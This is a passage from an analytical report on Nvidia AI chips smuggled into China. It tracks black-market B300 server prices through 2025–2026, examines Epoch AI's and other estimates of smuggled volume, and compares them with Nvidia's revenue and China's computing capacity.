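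The Commerce Department's records might provide some of the missing information. Warren alleges that the department cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, has agreed to testify in open session, according to Scott. The hearing is planned for December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear. The committee could ask him what his department told Nvidia about smuggling before October, and whether the department's own estimate of the total amount smuggled is negligible.

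## How much is smuggled: prices and estimates

Smuggled chips supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. They supplied only about 3 percent of the world's. Nvidia's phrase "drop in the bucket" could therefore be roughly fair as a description of smuggling's share of global computing power, but badly wrong for its share of China's. The estimate is also very uncertain, because nobody knows how many smugglers avoid getting caught. Black-market prices are easier to observe and have risen steeply in 2026, but prices can rise whether smuggling is increasing or decreasing.

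### What a B300 server costs in China

In early December 2026, sellers in China were asking about $3 million for a server with eight B300 chips. The Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) attributes this figure to the South China Morning Post. A week earlier, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gave a top price of $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) places the sellers in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, and puts the US price at $500,000 to $600,000.

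A year earlier, the Chinese price was close to the American one. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, gives a Chinese price of about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) for late 2025, when the server cost about $500,000 in the United States. Most of the increase in the Chinese price came after the spring. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites a mid-year price from the Financial Times, and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives one from early November. The autumn prices come from *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) about the people who trade these servers.

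| When | Asking price in China | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $570,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan | $0.8–1 million | 财经杂志, The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | more than 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | more than 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 财经杂志 |
| October 10, 2026 | more than 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 财经杂志 |
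| Early November 2026 | not given | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | not given | $3–3.4 million | HardverFokusz.hu |

The autumn figures from Caijing are for servers that a seller claims to have in stock. Buyers who can wait pay less. A contract dated September 8 set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery within four to eight weeks, when sellers were asking more than 15 million for a server available immediately.

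### What the markup means

Much of the markup probably reflects scarcity. Four industry sources told Reuters that supply dried up after US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026. The Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers were also holding up chips that both governments had approved. Nvidia told Reuters in April that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The high prices are some evidence for that claim, because competition would push them down if smugglers could bring in as many servers as they liked.

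The shortage has also raised the price of hardware already in China. A server with old A100s roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Many A100s entered China legally before the 2022 controls, so the cost of smuggling can't explain much of that increase.

The smuggler's risk adds to the price, but it probably accounts for a smaller part of the markup. Suppose customs officers seize 43 percent of a smuggler's servers, as they did in the Keelung case. The smuggler has to buy 100 servers to deliver 57, so each delivered server costs about $965,000 instead of $550,000. Freight, middlemen and extra pay for people who risk prison add to that cost. These risks have grown since the arrests in March, but probably not enough to raise the markup from under 15 percent to more than 400 percent.

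Demand has grown at the same time. The investment bank Morgan Stanley noted that MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that usage of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold from December 2025 to February and March 2026. Companies that serve those users need chips right away, and the B300 is one of the most efficient chips for serving them.

It is hard to see how anyone could profit by renting out a $3 million server. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. At that rate, a server with eight of them would bring in about $500,000 a year if rented around the clock. A server bought for $550,000 would pay for itself in 13 months, and one bought for $3 million would take six years, not counting electricity and repairs. In April, the highest rent Reuters found in China was lower than the US rate, at 190,000 yuan a month, apparently per server.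 Chinese rents have risen since, but they would have to be several times higher to justify a $3 million price. The few buyers at that price may be companies that can't rent what they need, or traders who hope to resell at $3.5 million.

The US rule on remote access has widened the gap between the B300 markets inside and outside China. Chinese customers who could no longer rent abroad or find a server to buy turned to domestic rentals, and B300 rents in China rose nearly 10 percent from mid-November, according to 方. US rents fell about 7 percent between October and late November. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. B300s were therefore unusually easy to find outside China just as their prices inside it reached a record. A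 smuggler who moves one server into China stands to gain more than $2 million.

### Why prices don't give a volume

A price of $3 million doesn't show whether ten servers are sold each month or a thousand, or whether smuggling is rising. In late 2025, the markup on a B300 was under 15 percent, probably because smuggled servers were plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about three times as much computing power that year as in 2024. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes a Financial Times report from the Biden years, which found that Nvidia's high-end chips were cheaper to access in China than in the United States. The steep prices of 2026 may mean that fewer servers are getting through, or that smuggling has grown more slowly than demand.

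Many of the quotes also don't lead to a sale. One middleman in the Caijing article flew to Shenzhen in August and heard that the owner of some B300s was staying at a hotel. Forty or fifty people were waiting outside, all middlemen. Two months later he had not completed a deal. Others in the trade had run restaurants or beauty salons. Counting offers overstates the number of servers for sale when several middlemen offer the same one.

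Rising prices give sellers a reason to break their contracts. If a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and the price reaches 13 million before it arrives, selling it to someone else brings in 6 million more. After paying the first buyer a 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million yuan, the seller is still nearly 4 million ahead. The same middleman believed that most B300s available for immediate sale came from broken contracts. An outsider could then count one server twice, as a promised delivery and as stock.

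Some people in the article had at least seen the hardware. Another middleman visited three warehouses in Hong Kong on September 3 and counted at least four B300 servers, along with H100 and H200 machines. An investor described a data center in the southwestern province of Guizhou with 64 B300s, 512 H200s and 128 H100s, all rented to a large internet company. The Chinese wording could refer to either chips or servers. Even if the numbers are for chips, this private site would have twice as many B300s as Lava found on China Telecom's network, but the only evidence is the investor's account.

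### The Financial Times's figure

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of chips had been smuggled over three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to a Reuters summary carried by The Standard. Reuters could not verify the figure. One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of the total.

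The most popular product at the time, a server with eight B200s, sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), according to DigiTimes. If buyers had spent the whole $1 billion on those servers, they would have received about 2,000 to 2,400 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 chips. The distributors also sold older and cheaper chips, so Epoch AI estimates the total at about 24,000.

The $1 billion is a minimum, since it covers only sales the reporters could document. Multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual figure, because the US was also blocking sales of the weaker H20 during most of those three months, which gave customers an unusually strong reason to turn to smugglers. The figure is also based on black-market prices. DigiTimes puts the markup on a B200 server at 50 percent, so the same goods might have cost about $670 million through normal channels.

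### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. H100 equivalents compare chips by how many eight-bit operations they can do per second, and a B300 counts as a little more than two. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is 466,000. These figures exclude rented chips that stay abroad. Epoch AI published the estimate on April 29, 2026, and it appears to be the latest version.

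The institute estimated the total both from how many chips left the legal supply chain, which it calls diversion, and from how many chips dealers sold inside China, which it calls resale. Every smuggled chip should be counted in both, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Both come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the range of results.

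**Diversion.** The institute collected a dozen alleged cases from indictments and news reports, with about 157,000 chips worth 282,000 H100 equivalents. It left out shipments known to have failed. In the Hao Global case, for example, it counted only the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of the total. This simplified version uses the middle of each range:

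1. Between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case reached China. The middle value is about 106,000 H100 equivalents.
2. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Somewhere between none and all of the missing 50,000 went to China. The middle value is about 55,000 H100 equivalents.
3. The ten smaller cases add about 28,000, for a total of roughly 190,000.
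4. Some reports are false or exaggerated, so the institute takes off about 20 percent. That leaves about 150,000.
5. Journalists and investigators discover only about a quarter of all smuggling. Dividing by 25 percent gives about 600,000.

The full simulation has a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate depends most on the last step, which adjusts for the share of smuggling that investigators discover. The same arithmetic gives 1.5 million if they discover 10 percent and about 190,000 if they discover 80 percent.

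Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips investigators discover. The institute based its guess partly on research into tax evasion, where the discovery rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. It argues that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments, which is less true of drug smuggling. This is reasonable, but chip smuggling may not resemble tax evasion closely. The institute also gives its range inconsistently, as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. If very large schemes are easier to find than small ones, investigators may have discovered more than a quarter of the chips, and the total would be lower than the institute's estimate.

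The institute's resale estimate multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. The institute assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The middle values, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Because some companies arrange their own imports, the institute assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such dealers, which raises the estimate to nearly 150,000 chips.

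The resale simulation for both years has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents. The number of dealers is easy to overestimate, as the crowd outside the Shenzhen hotel suggests. The Wall Street Journal spoke to 25 distributors and The New York Times to 11 stores, and some of the other dealers may have been middlemen without chips. If three middlemen pass one server along and each reports it as a sale, the estimate counts it three times.

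The institute averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, which uses specific quantities from court documents. The two figures, 530,000 and 700,000, are encouragingly close but not fully independent. Both rely on much of the same journalism, and some chips in the Super Micro case may be among those the Financial Times found on sale.

The institute also overstates its confidence when it calls a total above 300,000 H100 equivalents "almost certain", because its own range implies about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

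### Other estimates and newer evidence

An older estimate covers 2024 alone. Grunewald and Fist, working for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China that year, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. An earlier analysis from the same think tank, in late 2023, had found relatively little smuggling but expected it to grow. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later extended the 2024 estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares these figures with its own:

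| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (the think tank) | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100 equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The difference is larger in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. The three estimates do not independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on the think tank's method.

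No published estimate appears to cover smuggling in 2026. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 only in September 2025, so the estimates leave out most of the B300s smuggled into China. The crackdown could have reduced smuggling in 2026, but higher prices give smugglers a stronger reason to try.

Recent reporting bears on Epoch AI's assumptions. In November 2026, the Financial Times quoted sources who said that many of the chips Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported had gone to China, according to the Korean news report *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026). If all 50,000 missing GPUs went to China and the discovery rate stays the same, the simplified diversion estimate rises from about 600,000 to nearly 800,000 H100 equivalents. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally.

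Grunewald (2026) gives the newest overall figure in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writing that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably" make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This figure does not separate smuggled chips from those rented abroad. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 would give about the same combined share if Chinese companies had also been renting roughly 500,000 H100 equivalents abroad.

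Two other large figures are easy to mistake for smuggling totals. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings, power systems and purchases that may never happen. The article also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia supplied 34 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Some of those chips may have been smuggled, since Nvidia says the export rules have effectively shut it out of China's data-center market. But IDC may also have counted products that Nvidia was allowed to sell.

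### The same chips against different totals

Lava's four servers, which hold 32 chips in total, are tiny next to the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter in November 2026. At the normal price of about $550,000 each, the servers cost $2.2 million, or 0.002 percent of that revenue. In China they would cost $3 million each, or $12 million in total, which is about 0.01 percent, but Nvidia doesn't receive the black-market markup.

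The estimated value of smuggled chips is small compared with Nvidia's sales, but not negligible. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips comes to about $14.5 billion. That is about 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue of about $345 billion over the two fiscal years that roughly match 2024 and 2025. The institute's range for the number of chips gives 2 to 10 percent. The share of Nvidia's revenue that came from these chips was somewhat lower, since part of the money went to the server makers.

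Nvidia's rapid growth has made its claim easier to defend. If smugglers moved as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, at the same price, those chips would account for about 2 percent of Nvidia's sales at the current rate. An investor could reasonably ignore that share, because Nvidia would still be growing very fast without those sales.

The same chips make up a much larger share of China's computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled. The share is about a fifth at the low end of the institute's range and more than half at the high end. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would reduce these shares. Smuggled chips stay useful for years, so those that arrived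 in 2024 and 2025 still add to China's capacity, whereas Nvidia's revenue is counted afresh each quarter.

Training a leading Chinese model takes a small fraction of the estimated total. Unemployment Labs estimates that training Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to roughly 6,000 H100s.

| Chips | Compared with Nvidia's revenue | Compared with China's computing power at the end of 2025 | Compared with the chips used to train Kimi K3 |
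|---|---|---|---|
| Lava's 32 B300s | 0.002% of a quarter | 0.004% | about 1% |
| The Financial Times's $1 billion | 1–2% of a quarter in mid-2025 | about 2% | about 7 times as many |
| Epoch AI's median | about 4% of two years | about a third | about 110 times as many |

About 3,000 B300s would probably be enough to train a model like Kimi K3. At normal prices, they cost about $200 million, less than 0.2 percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. A training run that takes 75 days on 2,500 similar chips would take about 16 years on 32 B300s.

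Smuggled chips very likely make up at least 1 percent of China's computing power, or about 12,000 H100 equivalents, even if Epoch AI's guess about undiscovered cases is far too high. The chips that the Financial Times reported for a three-month period alone come to about 44,000 by Epoch AI's conversion. The few weeks of shipments that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case may also exceed 12,000, since many of those GPUs were more powerful than an H100.
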